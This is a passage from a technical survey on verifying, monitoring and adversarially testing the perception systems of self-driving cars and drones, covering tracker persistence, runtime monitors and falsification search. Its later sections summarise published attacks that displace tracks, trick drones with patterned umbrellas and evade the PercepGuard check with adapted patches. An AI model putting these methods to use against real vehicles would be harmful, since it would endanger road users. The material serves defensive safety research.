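Raising k lets tracks survive longer gaps, but they may not stay accurate. During a gap, the tracker keeps moving the box at the last estimated velocity, so an error in that velocity adds to the box's position error in every frame.

*Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) estimates how quickly this error grows. If each position estimate has variance σ² and the tracker calculates velocity from two successive positions, the velocity, in pixels per frame, has variance 2σ². T frames after the last detection, the predicted position has variance 2T²σ². The typical error (one standard deviation) is √2 · Tσ, which grows in proportion to the length of the gap.

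With σ = 1 pixel, the typical error after ten frames is 14 pixels. Pedestrians in MOT17 move sideways by 1.93 pixels per frame on average, so at that speed the tracker would get the direction wrong about one time in twelve. Cao and colleagues say that ten hidden frames can shift the estimate by as much as the size of a pedestrian near the camera, who is about 50 pixels wide, but by their formula a shift that large would be very rare after ten frames and typical only after 35.

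The formula is also a simplification. A real Kalman filter uses many earlier frames, which improves the velocity estimate. But a pedestrian may stop or turn while she is hidden, and no filter can predict that from her earlier positions.

The table shows the effect of increasing k for the detector whose misses repeat 80 per cent of the time, with a position error of σ = 1 pixel. The last column gives the chance that a 50-pixel box still overlaps enough for ByteTrack to match it after the longest gap the track survives, if the only error is sideways.

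| Misses survived (k) | Average time between deletions, pedestrian in view | Typical error at next detection | Chance of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 seconds | 8 pixels | over 99.9% |
| 14 | 1.5 minutes | 21 pixels | 88% |
| 30 | 54 minutes | 44 pixels | 55% |

After a gap of 30 frames, the pedestrian has a nearly even chance of getting a new track while her old one drifts on until the tracker deletes it. The matching assumption therefore becomes less reliable as k grows, and raising k alone can't make up for a detector with long gaps.

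When a lost track is matched to a new detection, Cao and colleagues' tracker partly corrects the track by filling in a virtual path from the last detection to the new one and rerunning the filter along it. This makes the track less likely to be lost again, but it doesn't help the planner while the pedestrian is hidden. During that time, the planner needs a region that contains her, and an engineer can prove that a region does so by assuming a maximum speed.

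### Verifying networks that process several frames

Some researchers have tried to directly verify networks that take video as input. These networks assign one class to a whole clip, and the proofs show that small changes to the clip don't change the class. *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos* (2019) computed upper and lower bounds on the largest safe change for networks with recurrent memory. Newer work mostly concerns 3D convolutional networks, which process a block of frames together.

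In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) verified a classifier of four-frame clips of handwritten digits. They tested ten clips, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 1/255, 2/255 or 3/255. At each limit, they proved the classifier robust on seven clips and left three undecided, taking about 36 seconds per clip. They say that adding frames or enlarging the images increases memory use and running time.

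Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, cite results for an earlier method, VideoStar, on 16-frame clips of traffic signs. VideoStar proved 91 per cent of 215 clips robust to perturbations of 1/255, taking 222 seconds on average, but only 57 per cent at 3/255, taking 1,044 seconds. Their own method took less than 0.2 seconds, but its times and success rates come from a variant that samples possible outputs, which they acknowledge is not a proof.

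They also have variants that do give proofs, which they tested on a network that chooses between three steering directions from 30 frames of 32 by 32 pixels. The network has two convolutional and three fully connected layers. They allowed changes only within a patch shared by successive frames, such as a sticker on a road sign. The network was correct and provably robust on 84 per cent of clips for changes of up to 0.01, and on 7 per cent for up to 0.1. Plain bound propagation on the same network proved no clips robust, even for changes of up to 0.001.

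Each extra frame makes the proofs harder because it adds pixels that can change. The 30 small frames contain 92,160 numbers, while a single colour frame of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels contains 6.2 million. Even for full-size frames, these proofs wouldn't establish permanence, because a class for the whole clip doesn't show whether the network kept track of each object.

The theorem about the tracker could reduce the work of proving persistence. With k = 5, an engineer could take a recorded clip and prove, for one frame in every six, that the detector still detects the pedestrian under all permitted changes. A clip of 250 frames would need 41 single-image proofs. The engineer would also have to prove that each detection is close enough to the predicted box, whatever the detector's output in the frames between. Nobody seems to have done this for a real detector and tracker, and the result would cover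 only small changes to that clip.

Tumlin and colleagues also checked three requirements on TinyYOLO, a small object detector, in about two minutes each. The check uses sampling, and under its guarantee up to one in 1,000 random variations of an image may produce outputs outside the computed range. It doesn't bound how often the detector misses pedestrians on the road, or how many misses come in a row.

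### What blocks an end-to-end proof

Proving permanence from camera images to object list would require a definition of which image sequences show the same pedestrian, and nobody has one. It would also require tools that can handle both neural networks and temporal properties. Fulton and colleagues pointed out that tools for temporal properties typically work on models with 10 to 15 equations, while network verifiers handle large inputs but don't cover temporal properties. The video verifiers have begun to handle both, but only for small networks and short clips.

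Matching detections to tracks also makes verification harder, because a slight shift in one box can change which track gets which detection. Ten tracks can be paired with ten detections in 3.6 million ways, and a verifier that has only a range for each box's coordinates may have to follow many of these pairings through all later frames.

Learned trackers may have no separate matching step or miss counter to inspect. Zhang and colleagues describe trackers that find each tracked object in the next frame using attention, which weighs the relevance of different parts of a network's input. Whether an object persists then depends on the network's learned parameters, so the proof about the counter doesn't apply. NNV3 can't yet handle attention, and Varghese and colleagues call verifying large video transformers, which rely on it, an open problem.

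An engineer can still place a small handwritten program behind a learned tracker. If an object disappears from the tracker's list, the program keeps it for another k frames at its predicted position. The deletion proof then applies to this program, whatever the network does. But false detections also stay on the list k frames longer. The program must also recognise when a "new" object is an old one with a different identifier, so it still depends on the matching assumption.

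## Checking recorded and live output without labels

The proof about deleting tracks leaves open how many frames in a row a real component's detector misses and whether its tracker matches detections to the right tracks. A monitor can catch many failures of both kinds without labels by checking the component's output, either from a recording or while the car is driving.

### Reading a recording backwards

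Whether an "always" or "until" formula is true in one frame depends on whether it is true in the next, so a monitor can start at the last frame and work back to the first. □φ ("always φ") is true in a frame if φ is true in that frame and □φ is true in the next. "φ until ψ" is true in a frame if ψ is true in that frame, or if φ is true in that frame and "φ until ψ" is true in the next.

The table shows this for a made-up recording in which the component loses pedestrian 2 for one frame. The requirement is that every object in one frame also appears in the next.

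| Frame | Identifiers | Every object is in the next frame | True from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2 | True (no next frame) | True |
| 3 | 1 | True | True |
| 2 | 1, 2 | False | False |
| 1 | 1, 2 | True | False |
| 0 | 1, 2 | True | False |

The verdict on the whole recording is in the last column for frame 0. The third column locates the violation in frame 2.

One pass is enough here because the requirement compares only identifiers. If a requirement compares boxes or measures elapsed time, the monitor also needs the earlier frame that the formula has stored. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' program then makes a separate backward pass for each frame that could be the stored one, so doubling the length of a recording makes the check take about four times as long.

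### Why some formulas take too long to check

Running time grows much faster if a formula stores several frames and uses them together, because the monitor may have to try every combination of frames. With three stored frames and a recording of 1,000, there are a billion combinations, and each additional stored frame multiplies that number by 1,000. For unrestricted formulas, the problem is PSPACE-hard, so no known algorithm solves it in time that grows only polynomially with the length of the formula and the recording.

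The usual restriction is that no part of a formula may use more than one stored frame. The monitor can then evaluate the innermost part for every possible stored frame, save the results in a table, and look them up when it evaluates the next part. Most of the persistence requirements meet this restriction. The rule that an object must reappear on the side where it left violates it, because the rule stores a second frame while still using the first.

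For restricted formulas that don't compare regions, the running time is at most proportional to

m^q · v · |φ| · n²,

where m is the largest number of objects in any frame, q the number of object variables, v the number of stored frames, |φ| the length of the formula and n the number of frames. For a given formula, q is fixed and the time is polynomial. Comparing boxes adds to the cost, and an unsuitable way of storing regions can make it exponential again. Hekmatnejad and colleagues avoid this with quadtrees, which divide an image into smaller and smaller squares down to a fixed resolution.

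Checking time rises steeply with the number of objects. The requirement that every disappearance has an occluder uses three object variables, so doubling the objects should make the check take eight times as long. On 25 frames, the measured times were 0.06 seconds for up to five objects, 0.44 for ten, 2.4 for 20 and 20 for 40. On 200 frames with up to 24 objects, the check took 47 seconds. At 25 frames a second, that video lasts eight seconds, so the program is fast enough for recordings but not for live video from a moving car.

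### What changes in a moving car

A live monitor must check frames as they arrive instead of starting at the last one, so some verdicts come late. Suppose a new object must receive a class within one second. If the class arrives after 0.2 seconds, the monitor can report success immediately. If no class arrives, it can report failure only after the full second, by which time a car moving at 20 m/s has travelled 20 metres.

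Some requirements can't be fully checked during a drive. A monitor can detect a violation of "an object never changes class" at any moment, but it can't confirm that the requirement holds until the drive is over. It can't detect a violation of "a lost object eventually returns" during the drive, because the object might still return. A useful live requirement therefore needs a time limit.

PerceMon, a live monitor by Balakrishnan and colleagues, accepts a formula only if a fixed number of earlier and later frames is enough to evaluate it. It keeps those frames in a buffer and delays each verdict until the later ones have arrived.

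An engineer can avoid the delay by writing requirements about the past, but the wording determines which failures the monitor catches. PerceMon's requirement that objects don't come from nowhere raises an alarm when an object suddenly appears, but not when a pedestrian disappears from the list and never returns. A requirement that every object in the previous frame also appear in the current one would raise an alarm in the first frame without her, and it also uses only the past.

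Balakrishnan and colleagues tested PerceMon in the driving simulator CARLA, using the YOLO object detector and a tracker from the SORT family. In one scene, a cyclist crosses a badly lit road after sunset. In the other, a half-hidden pedestrian suddenly steps out. They added between one and ten other vehicles and timed the checks for two requirements, the one about sudden appearances and one about overlapping boxes. With two objects, each check took about 7 microseconds per frame. With ten, the checks took 0.54 and 0.63 milliseconds, a small part of the 40 milliseconds between frames at 25 frames a second.

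These times show that live monitoring is feasible for simple requirements and few objects, but they are a poor guide to performance on a crowded street. The times rose 39-fold and 27-fold between five and ten objects, while two object variables would suggest a fourfold rise. The paper doesn't report how many alarms were raised or how many were justified, so it is evidence only about speed.

### What recordings have revealed

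#### Comparing two detectors

In 2019, Balakrishnan and colleagues monitored the output of two detectors, YOLO and SqueezeDet, and compared the results. Such a comparison can show which detector has steadier output, but not which is right more often. A detector can also raise fewer alarms because it finds fewer objects, so a fair comparison needs the number of objects each detector reports and its recall on labelled data.

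#### Inconsistent labels in KITTI

A monitor can check labels made by people as easily as a detector's output. Hekmatnejad and colleagues applied the occluder requirement to cars and other objects that annotators had marked "largely occluded" in the KITTI tracking data. They found inconsistent labels in 17 of the 21 sequences. Checking one sequence of 390 images took less than two seconds and produced alarms in three frames. In each, a car's label had changed from "partly occluded" to "largely occluded" since the previous frame.

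This check takes little effort and finds labels worth reviewing. It doesn't measure how common label errors are, because the result counts sequences, and a single doubtful label puts a sequence among the 17. Some alarms could also be false, since an unlabelled wall or lamp post can hide a car.

#### Flickering cars

Programmers have long used assertions, which are short checks in code that report when something impossible has happened. Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, applied the idea to the output of neural networks. They wrote each check in at most 60 lines of ordinary Python, without a temporal logic. For each check, they picked 50 alarms at random and looked at the images to see whether the network had made a mistake.

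| Check | What raises an alarm | Alarms with a network error |
|---|---|---|
| Flicker | An object vanishes and quickly returns | 96% |
| Appear | An object is present only briefly | 88% |
| Multibox | Three vehicle boxes overlap heavily | 100% |
| Agree | Lidar and camera detections don't match | 98% |

In the remaining flicker and appear alarms, the detections were right but the program had linked them to the wrong objects. If these count as errors too, every alarm from both checks was correct.

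The precision is impressive, but even 50 correct alarms out of 50 are consistent with up to 6 per cent of alarms being false. The flicker and appear figures also come from a single night-time street video. The nuScenes driving recordings had only two labelled frames a second, too few to check for flicker.

Kang and colleagues also used the alarms to improve the detector. When the detection of a car flickers, software can fill in the missing box from the frames on either side, which gives a new training label without an annotator. They retrained the detector on 750 frames that had raised flicker alarms and 250 random frames. Its mean average precision rose from 34.4 to 49.9, a relative gain of about 45 per cent. Part of the gain may have come from training on night-time video, since the detector had previously learned from still photographs. A comparison with 1,000 random frames, labelled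 by the same software, would have shown how much using the flagged frames contributed.

#### Checks learned from old labels

Someone has to think of each handwritten check. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (Kang, Arechiga and colleagues, 2022) instead presents Fixy, a system that uses existing labels to learn what is normal. Fixy estimates how likely each box volume and speed is for each class, then ranks new tracks by the average logarithm of these likelihoods. To find a detector's errors, it reverses the ranking so that the least plausible tracks come first.

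The researchers removed every error that the flicker, appear and multibox checks had already found, then ran Fixy on the remaining output from five scenes. Of its ten highest-ranked candidates per scene, 82 per cent were real errors, compared with 42 per cent for the common alternative of picking detections with borderline confidence. Fixy found a truck whose boxes overlapped from frame to frame but changed implausibly. The flicker check could not catch it because the track had no gaps. Some of the errors Fixy found had a confidence of 95 per cent.

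Fixy can therefore catch some persistent wrong tracks that the other checks miss. But because it measures how unusual something is, it may rank a real but extra-long lorry as a likely error and overlook a phantom of ordinary size and speed. It also depends on the old labels, so gaps in them affect its results.

### Monitors that compare images

All these checks read a list of objects. Some robots don't produce one, and in Waymo's cars the planning stage also receives embeddings, which are long vectors without an assigned meaning. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write requirements directly about such vectors in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*. An engineer supplies reference images of a situation, such as a robot's gripper not holding anything. A pretrained network turns the reference images and the current camera image into vectors,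 and the condition is true if the current vector is close enough to one of the reference vectors.

In an example from Kapoor and colleagues, the gripper must stay empty and the distance limit is 0.409. Over four frames, the distances are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The margin below the limit shrinks from 0.082 to 0.006 over the first three frames. It turns negative in the fourth, when the gripper has grasped the object, and the monitor raises an alarm. Temporal operators combine such conditions, for example to require that the gripper doesn't drop an object before reaching the deposit box. In tests on robot manipulation, they report strong agreement with monitors that had access to the true state.

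This allows monitoring of things that are hard to express as boxes, but the condition "close to the reference images" is itself a learned classifier with no direct specification. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that closeness may not match the intended meaning. They set the limit by conformal calibration, which helps only if the calibration images resemble those the robot will encounter. The logic also cannot express "for every object", so it can describe a scene but cannot require that each of five pedestrians persists.

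#### Whether a track still follows the same object

A tracker can also continue a track while it drifts onto something else. *Can 4D Foundation Models Remember?* (He, Averbuch-Elor and Ma, 2026) deals with a similar problem in networks that reconstruct or generate moving three-dimensional scenes from a video. The paper examines whether such a network still represents an object, such as a motorcycle, after it has left the picture.

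The permanence test uses 360-degree recordings, which show every direction at once. The network receives an ordinary view cut from the recording, in which an object such as a motorcycle leaves the picture halfway through. It must then generate a second view that follows the object throughout. The permanence score is the share of generated frames in which a tracker called SAM2 still finds the object and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, confirms that the object is there.

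The tracker isn't enough on its own, because it may keep following a region of the image after the motorcycle has turned into something unrecognisable. A vision-language model that judges frames one by one could accept a similar motorcycle on the other side of the street, since it has no record of where the first one was. The score is therefore the fraction of frames that pass both checks. If the tracker passes 80 frames out of 100, the vision-language model passes 75, and 70 pass both, the score is 0.70.

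He and colleagues found that every network they tested did substantially worse once the object had left the input view. An engineer could apply the double test to ordinary tracks by having a second model compare the image inside each box with earlier images of the same track. The 360-degree recordings would also help, because they show where an object went after leaving a narrower camera's view, though they can't show what happened to someone behind a van.

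### How to read an alarm

An alarm shows that the output and the requirement don't fit together. To find out why, an engineer replays a few frames on either side with the boxes drawn in. For an alarm that a pedestrian has vanished, these are the main possibilities:

| Explanation | What the replay shows |
|---|---|
| Wrong detection | She is still in view and the detector missed her, or she was never there |
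| Wrong identity | There is a box in the right place, with a new identifier |
| Wrong label | The box is there, but its class has changed to cyclist |
| Wrong requirement | She walked behind a hedge, which the component doesn't report |

Each explanation needs a different repair. A missed pedestrian is a reason to collect more training data, and a new identifier is a reason to check the matching step. If the formula is wrong, changing the detector to satisfy it could make the detector worse. In Kang and colleagues' sample of 50 appear alarms, 44 involved a detector error and six involved only a wrong identity, so blaming the detector for all 50 would have wasted some effort.

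Raw detections, including those the component normally discards, are also worth recording. If the detector found the pedestrian with a confidence of 0.38 but the threshold was 0.4, the threshold may be the problem.

### Errors that raise no alarm

A detector that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every persistence requirement. Hekmatnejad and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that the object detector always detects objects. A detector that labels a pedestrian as a lamp post throughout also satisfies these requirements.

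The number of alarms can fall as a component gets worse. If a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames, a detector that misses her in ten separate frames will cause up to ten alarms about her disappearance, while one that misses her in all 100 will cause none. A team that rewards its developers for fewer alarms, or trains a network to avoid them, could therefore end up with a component that reports fewer people. Automatic corrections carry the same risk. Kang and colleagues' software can resolve a flicker by adding the missing box or by removing the others, and removing them would teach the detector to ignore a real pedestrian.

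Labels can be consistently wrong too. Kang and colleagues bought labels for 1,000 random frames from Scale AI, a company that labels data for several makers of self-driving cars. They checked the 469 boxes by hand and found 32 with the wrong class. An automatic check that each object kept the same class across frames caught only four of these. Kang and colleagues don't explain why the check missed the other 28. Some objects may have had the same wrong class every time, and others may have appeared in only one of the sampled frames.

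A second source of information can catch some consistent errors. If the lidar detects an obstacle and the camera never does, the agree check raises an alarm even though each output is steady. A second detector can also catch errors in labels. In one recording used for Fixy, other vehicles hid a motorcycle for all but a fraction of a second, and both the labelling company and an internal audit missed it. A lidar detector had found the motorcycle, and Fixy ranked its track as a likely missing label.

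A second source helps less if it misses the same people as the first, which can happen when both are networks trained on the same labels. If both miss someone, only a labelled recording or a person watching the road can reveal it.

### What a car can do about an alarm

A check must be extremely reliable before a car can brake hard in response to its alarms. A monitor that checks 20 objects at 25 frames a second makes 1.8 million checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car gets nearly two false alarms an hour, and braking hard each time would soon cause a rear-end collision. A precision of 96 per cent doesn't show that the monitor is reliable enough, because precision measures the share of alarms that are correct, not how often alarms occur.

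Another problem is that the flicker check raises an alarm only after the missing object returns. That is fine for choosing training data but too late for braking. An alarm at the first missing frame comes in time but will more often be false. The appear check can also raise false alarms. A one-second limit would flag the half-hidden motorcycle, which was real and close to the car.

The response to a doubtful alarm should do little harm if the alarm is false. If a pedestrian vanishes from plain view, the car can keep her on the list at her predicted position and start to slow down gently. At 20 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² for half a second lowers the speed to 19 m/s. If the pedestrian is really there and the car then brakes at 7 m/s², it stops about three metres shorter than it would have without slowing first. If she was a false detection, the passengers will hardly notice the slowing. The car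 should brake hard only if she is in its path and a further check, such as lidar returns from her predicted position, supports the alarm.

Some alarms don't justify changing how the vehicle drives. If the label on a car parked across the road changes from "car" to "truck", the monitor can save the frames for the engineers without alerting the planner.

A long series of alarms is different because it suggests that the component itself is failing, perhaps from a dirty lens. Kang and colleagues say an assertion could, for example, shut down an autopilot, though they had not thoroughly tested their checks in real-time systems. Shutting down requires a driver who is ready to take over. A driverless car has to stop somewhere safe, and it may need the suspect component to find such a place. The fallback therefore needs at least one sensor and one detection method that the fault hasn't affected.

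## Adversarial testing: searching for violations

Adversarial testing uses a search program to look for runs that violate the formal requirement. These may involve events that are rare in ordinary recordings, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van at the worst possible moment. The requirement determines whether each run passes or fails, so nobody has to label any images. In a simulator, the program also has the true position of every simulated pedestrian, so it can catch a component that never reports a pedestrian, which a monitor reading only the component's output can't.

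Engineers call this kind of search falsification. It usually works like this:

1. The engineer describes a family of scenes by a few numbers, such as positions, speeds, the brightness of the light and the size of whatever blocks the view.
2. A simulator runs the whole system with one choice of these numbers.
3. A program calculates how close the run came to violating the requirement.
4. An optimizer uses the scores so far to choose the numbers for the next run. The loop continues until a run violates the requirement or the time runs out.

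### A pedestrian behind a parked van

Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s past a parked van. A pedestrian walks 5 metres behind the van, hidden from the car, then steps into the car's path. The perception component drops her from the object list as soon as the van hides her. When she reappears, it needs half a second to confirm a new track, and the car covers 5 metres in that time. The car then brakes at 5 m/s² and needs another 10 metres to stop.

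The engineer varies two numbers. One is her walking speed w, between 0.5 and 2.5 m/s. The other is d, the car's distance from the place where she will step out, measured when she disappears. It lies between 10 and 60 metres. She is hidden for 5/w seconds, so when she steps out the car is

g = d − 50/w

metres away. If g is negative, the car has already passed. The requirement is that the car has either passed or has enough room to stop:

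g ≤ 0 ∨ g ≥ 15.

The score follows from the formula. The condition g ≤ 0 scores −g, the condition g ≥ 15 scores g − 15, and "or" takes the higher of the two. A positive score means that the car avoids her, and a negative score means a collision. A search might go like this:

| Run | Walking speed w (m/s) | Distance d (m) | Car's distance when she steps out, g (m) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 60 | 35 | 20 |
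| 2 | 2.0 | 50 | 25 | 10 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 50 | 18.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 50 | 10 | −5 |

In run 4, the car hits her. If the component had kept her original track, it wouldn't have needed the half-second to confirm a new one, and the car would have stopped just in time.

A tester who tried only the extreme values would have found nothing, because all four combinations of slowest or fastest and nearest or farthest score at least 10. Random testing would have worked, since about 23 per cent of all combinations end in a collision. But suppose the component loses her only if she is also wearing dark clothes, it is raining and the sun is low, and each of these holds in a tenth of the simulated scenes. Then only about one random run in 4,300 would fail, and a search guided by scores could save a lot of time.

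Engineers often write requirements over time in signal temporal logic, which describes quantities that change continuously, such as distance and speed. The score for "always" is the lowest score during the run, the score for "and" is the lower of the two scores, and "not" reverses the sign. If the car must always stay more than 2 metres from the pedestrian, the score is the smallest distance during the run minus 2.

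These scores can misdirect an optimizer's search. If a requirement combines a distance in metres with a confidence between 0 and 1, the confidence nearly always has the smaller margin, so the distance may have no effect on the search until the engineer rescales the two. If the formula only makes a yes-or-no check of whether the pedestrian is on the list, the score doesn't change as the detector's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.51, so the optimizer can't use it to detect that a failure is close.

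### Misclassifications that cause a crash

A camera image contains far too many numbers to search in this way. *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) tests a simulated emergency-braking system without searching over pixels. In the simulation, a car approaches a stationary vehicle. While the vehicle is more than 30 metres away, an image classifier has to recognise it and alert the system. Radar measures the distance over the last 30 metres. The distance must never fall to zero.

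They first simulated the car with a perfect classifier, then with one that is always wrong. The classifier matters only for starting speeds and distances that are safe in the first simulation and unsafe in the second. In the van example, these would be the runs where the pedestrian steps out at least 10 metres ahead, because at shorter distances the car can't stop in time, no matter what the component reports.

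They generated road pictures for the speeds and distances where the classifier matters, varying the other vehicle's sideways position, its distance and the brightness. They tested each of two published classifiers on 1,000 of these pictures. One of them, AlexNet, tended to miss vehicles in the middle of the road. They then ran the full simulation to see which of its mistakes led to a crash.

| Starting speed (mph) | Starting distance (m) | Score | Result |
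|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | −24.60 | Crash |
| 27 | 45 | −23.86 | Crash |
| 31 | 56 | −24.38 | Crash |
| 24 | 35 | 7.40 | No crash |
| 25 | 45 | 7.67 | No crash |
| 28 | 50 | 9.93 | No crash |

When Dreossi and colleagues moved the other vehicle sideways in the picture for the 27 mph run, the classifier recognised it and the score rose to 9.09, so the missed detection did contribute to that crash. The crash is still odd, because a car braking at 7 m/s² from 25 mph needs only about 9 metres to stop, and the radar covers the last 30 metres. The braking controller or the vehicle model may therefore also have contributed.

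Seshia, Jha and Dreossi (2020), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, argue for this kind of search in general. A semantic adversarial example is an input that makes a network fail after a meaningful change to the scene, such as moving a car or turning it around. Most research on adversarial examples instead makes tiny changes to pixels. They accept that pixel changes matter for security, but would give priority to natural changes that make the whole system fail. This saves effort, because a mistake about a vehicle too far away to matter may not need fixing.

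Three numbers are enough to describe one car on an empty road, but a busy junction needs many more. For such scenes, they recommend languages like Scenic, in which an engineer writes a short program that describes a range of scenes and how likely each is. The program might place a van near the kerb and a pedestrian at a random point behind it. They describe VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing systems that use machine learning, as an initial step towards searching large ranges of scenes efficiently.

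### Attacks that displace a track

An attacker can also search for violations, and may be able to alter what the camera sees. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, found that it is difficult to attack persistence in the obvious way, by making the detector miss an object until the tracker deletes it. If the tracker keeps unmatched tracks for 60 frames, or two seconds of their video, the attack has to succeed in 60 consecutive frames to be certain of working.

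They found that disturbing the track's estimated velocity takes far fewer frames. In the disturbed frames, the detector reports a car slightly to one side of its true position. The tracker matches the shifted box to the same car and estimates that the car is moving sideways. Once the disturbance ends, the tracker's predicted position may be so far off that the correct detection no longer matches the track.

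The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average to displace the track. With three disturbed frames, or a tenth of a second, it succeeded in nearly 100 per cent of cases, while attacks that only hid the object succeeded in at most 25 per cent. A single frame was enough in 30 or 50 per cent of cases, depending on how much weight the tracker gave new detections.

The proof about the tracker's deletion rule still holds during such an attack, but its matching assumption fails. A longer memory makes one effect worse, because the displaced track can stay on the list for the full 60 frames. A parked car may seem to pull out, so the car behind brakes unnecessarily. Conversely, a car ahead may seem to leave the road, and its real position is missing from the list for six frames while the tracker confirms a new track.

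Some of the persistence requirements should catch this, because the real car reappears on the list as a new object in plain view, and the displaced box may contain no laser returns. Jia and colleagues didn't test such checks. They also worked only with recorded video, using 20 clips they picked by hand from a random sample of 100. They counted an attack as successful if the car's detection no longer matched any existing track, whether or not this would have caused a crash.

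#### Physical and recent tests

*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on real drones that follow a person. Such a drone keeps its distance by keeping the box it draws around the person the same size. A patterned umbrella made the tracker draw a smaller box, so the drone moved closer. This worked every time on a drone the researchers had built themselves, whose tracking network they knew in full. They also brought down or captured commercial drones without knowing how their software worked. The tracker never loses its target in this attack, so it would still meet a requirement that the track persist. However, the drones track a single object with a camera, and a car that also measures distance by lidar should be harder to fool in this way.

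A fixed pattern may go undetected even though it can't change as the car moves. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026), such a pattern had a different effect from each viewing angle, so the reported box shifted smoothly as the car drove past and the planner braked unnecessarily. The tests used public datasets, so they don't show how often the attack would work on a road.

### Checking whether an object moves like its class

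An attack that makes a car look like a pedestrian doesn't automatically make the car move like one. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) uses this in a check called PercepGuard. A small neural network predicts the object's class from the positions and sizes of its bounding boxes across frames, without using the image. PercepGuard raises an alarm if this prediction differs from the detector's. It needs about five frames.

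The PercepGuard paper tests its method against simulated patches that make a detector classify cars as people. Some attackers didn't know about PercepGuard, while others had its full details and designed their patches to evade it. The table gives the share of successful misclassifications that PercepGuard detected, for images of 416 by 416 pixels.

| Area the attacker could change | Attacker unaware of the check | Attacker aware of the check |
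|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 pixels | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| 40 × 40 pixels | 100% | 90.3% |
| 60 × 60 pixels | 100% | 85.7% |
| More than half the image | Not reported | 42.4% |

With the 60-pixel patch, about one attempt in eight fooled both the detector and the check. An attacker who can try ten times would therefore probably succeed at least once.

Adding the car's own speed and the object's relative speed helps, because a "person" who keeps pace with a car on a motorway is suspicious. With both speeds, PercepGuard detected 99.4 per cent of attacks by aware attackers using 60-pixel patches. The speeds may not account for the whole improvement over 85.7 per cent, because that figure comes from real video and this one from simulated driving. When the attacker could also falsify both speeds, detection fell to 72.7 per cent.

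In driving tests, Man and colleagues also displayed pictures and patches with a projector or on a monitor mounted on the back of a truck. PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks, missing two in which the vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a plausible speed for a pedestrian. The optimized patches were only 20 pixels wide, so the road test didn't cover the sizes at which aware attackers did best in simulation.

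False alarms are a bigger obstacle to everyday use. PercepGuard wrongly raised an alarm for 5 per cent of ordinary tracks. The driving videos used for testing come from a collection with about 130,000 objects in less than 18 hours of footage. If the same rate applied to all of those objects, a car would get about six false alarms a minute.

#### How the check held up in later work

Other researchers report less favourable results. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked tracks and reports an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.781. Detecting 99 per cent of attacks with 5 per cent false alarms would give about 0.97 on a test set with equal numbers of attacked and ordinary tracks. A different mix of tracks may partly explain the difference.

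A 2024 attack on lidar shifts boxes slightly, without changing the class, to mislead the software that predicts where other vehicles will go. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports that PercepGuard detected 4 of 400 attacked scenes. That is below its false-alarm rate on ordinary tracks, so in practice an alarm would be no evidence of this attack. PercepGuard is meant to detect wrong classes, so it didn't fail at its intended task, but the result shows that an attacker can do harm while every object moves plausibly for its class.

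*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) describes another check, which compares the objects in a lidar frame with those expected from earlier motion. It reports detecting 91 per cent of fake cars. Muller, Man and colleagues (2024), in *VOGUES*, report that attackers who knew about their check needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking. Such checks are worth having because they make attacks harder, but these results don't show that an informed attacker can't succeed.

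A tester can include the check in the search by looking for runs in which the vehicle violates its safety requirement and the check raises no alarm in time. This is a fairer test than replaying old attacks, because a real attacker would also adapt to the check.

### When a search finds nothing

A search that finds no violations doesn't prove that none exist. Dreossi and colleagues write that one can't expect to prove correctness for the kind of system they tested, which may include components whose inner workings are unknown. Testing also leaves gaps. Their 1,000 pictures, spread evenly over three dimensions, are about a tenth of the range apart in each direction, so a smaller pocket of failures can easily fall between them. For the second classifier, Inception-v3, the team found a single misclassified picture surrounded by correctly classified ones.

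If n randomly drawn runs all pass, the 3/n bound limits the failure rate in the simulated scenes. An optimizer doesn't draw its runs at random, so they give no such bound. They may still be better evidence than the same number of random runs, but only if the optimizer is good at finding failures in this system.

An engineer can test whether a search is able to find violations by planting a fault, such as making the tracker delete hidden pedestrians after half a second, and running the search again. If the search misses a fault this serious, its failure to find violations in the original system is very little evidence that there are none. A supplier who reports a search that found no violations should also state the range of every parameter, the number of runs and the requirement being checked. Without the ranges, a buyer can't tell whether the search included any pedestrians behind vans.

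### Simulated failures and real roads

A failure in simulation may not happen on a real road. The detector may miss a simulated pedestrian because her coat has an unrealistic texture, or the braking model may be wrong. In the studies that Habeeb and colleagues cite, most simulated failures also occurred on a real track, but each new failure still needs checking.

PercepGuard's tests allow a rough comparison between simulated and real-world attacks. In simulation, 20-pixel patches designed without regard to the check fooled the detector in 83 per cent of cases. On the road, the figure was 52 per cent with the monitor and 27 per cent with the projector. The comparison is only rough because the simulated attacks changed cars into people, while the road tests used a truck. The defence also performed worse on real images. When Man and colleagues trained PercepGuard on simulated driving and ran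 it on real video, it wrongly raised alarms for 17 per cent of ordinary tracks.

An engineer can recreate an important simulated failure on a test track, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian. If the component fails there too, the failure is real, however crude the simulator was. If it doesn't, the engineer should vary the speed, light and position a little before dismissing the result, because the component may still fail at slightly different values.

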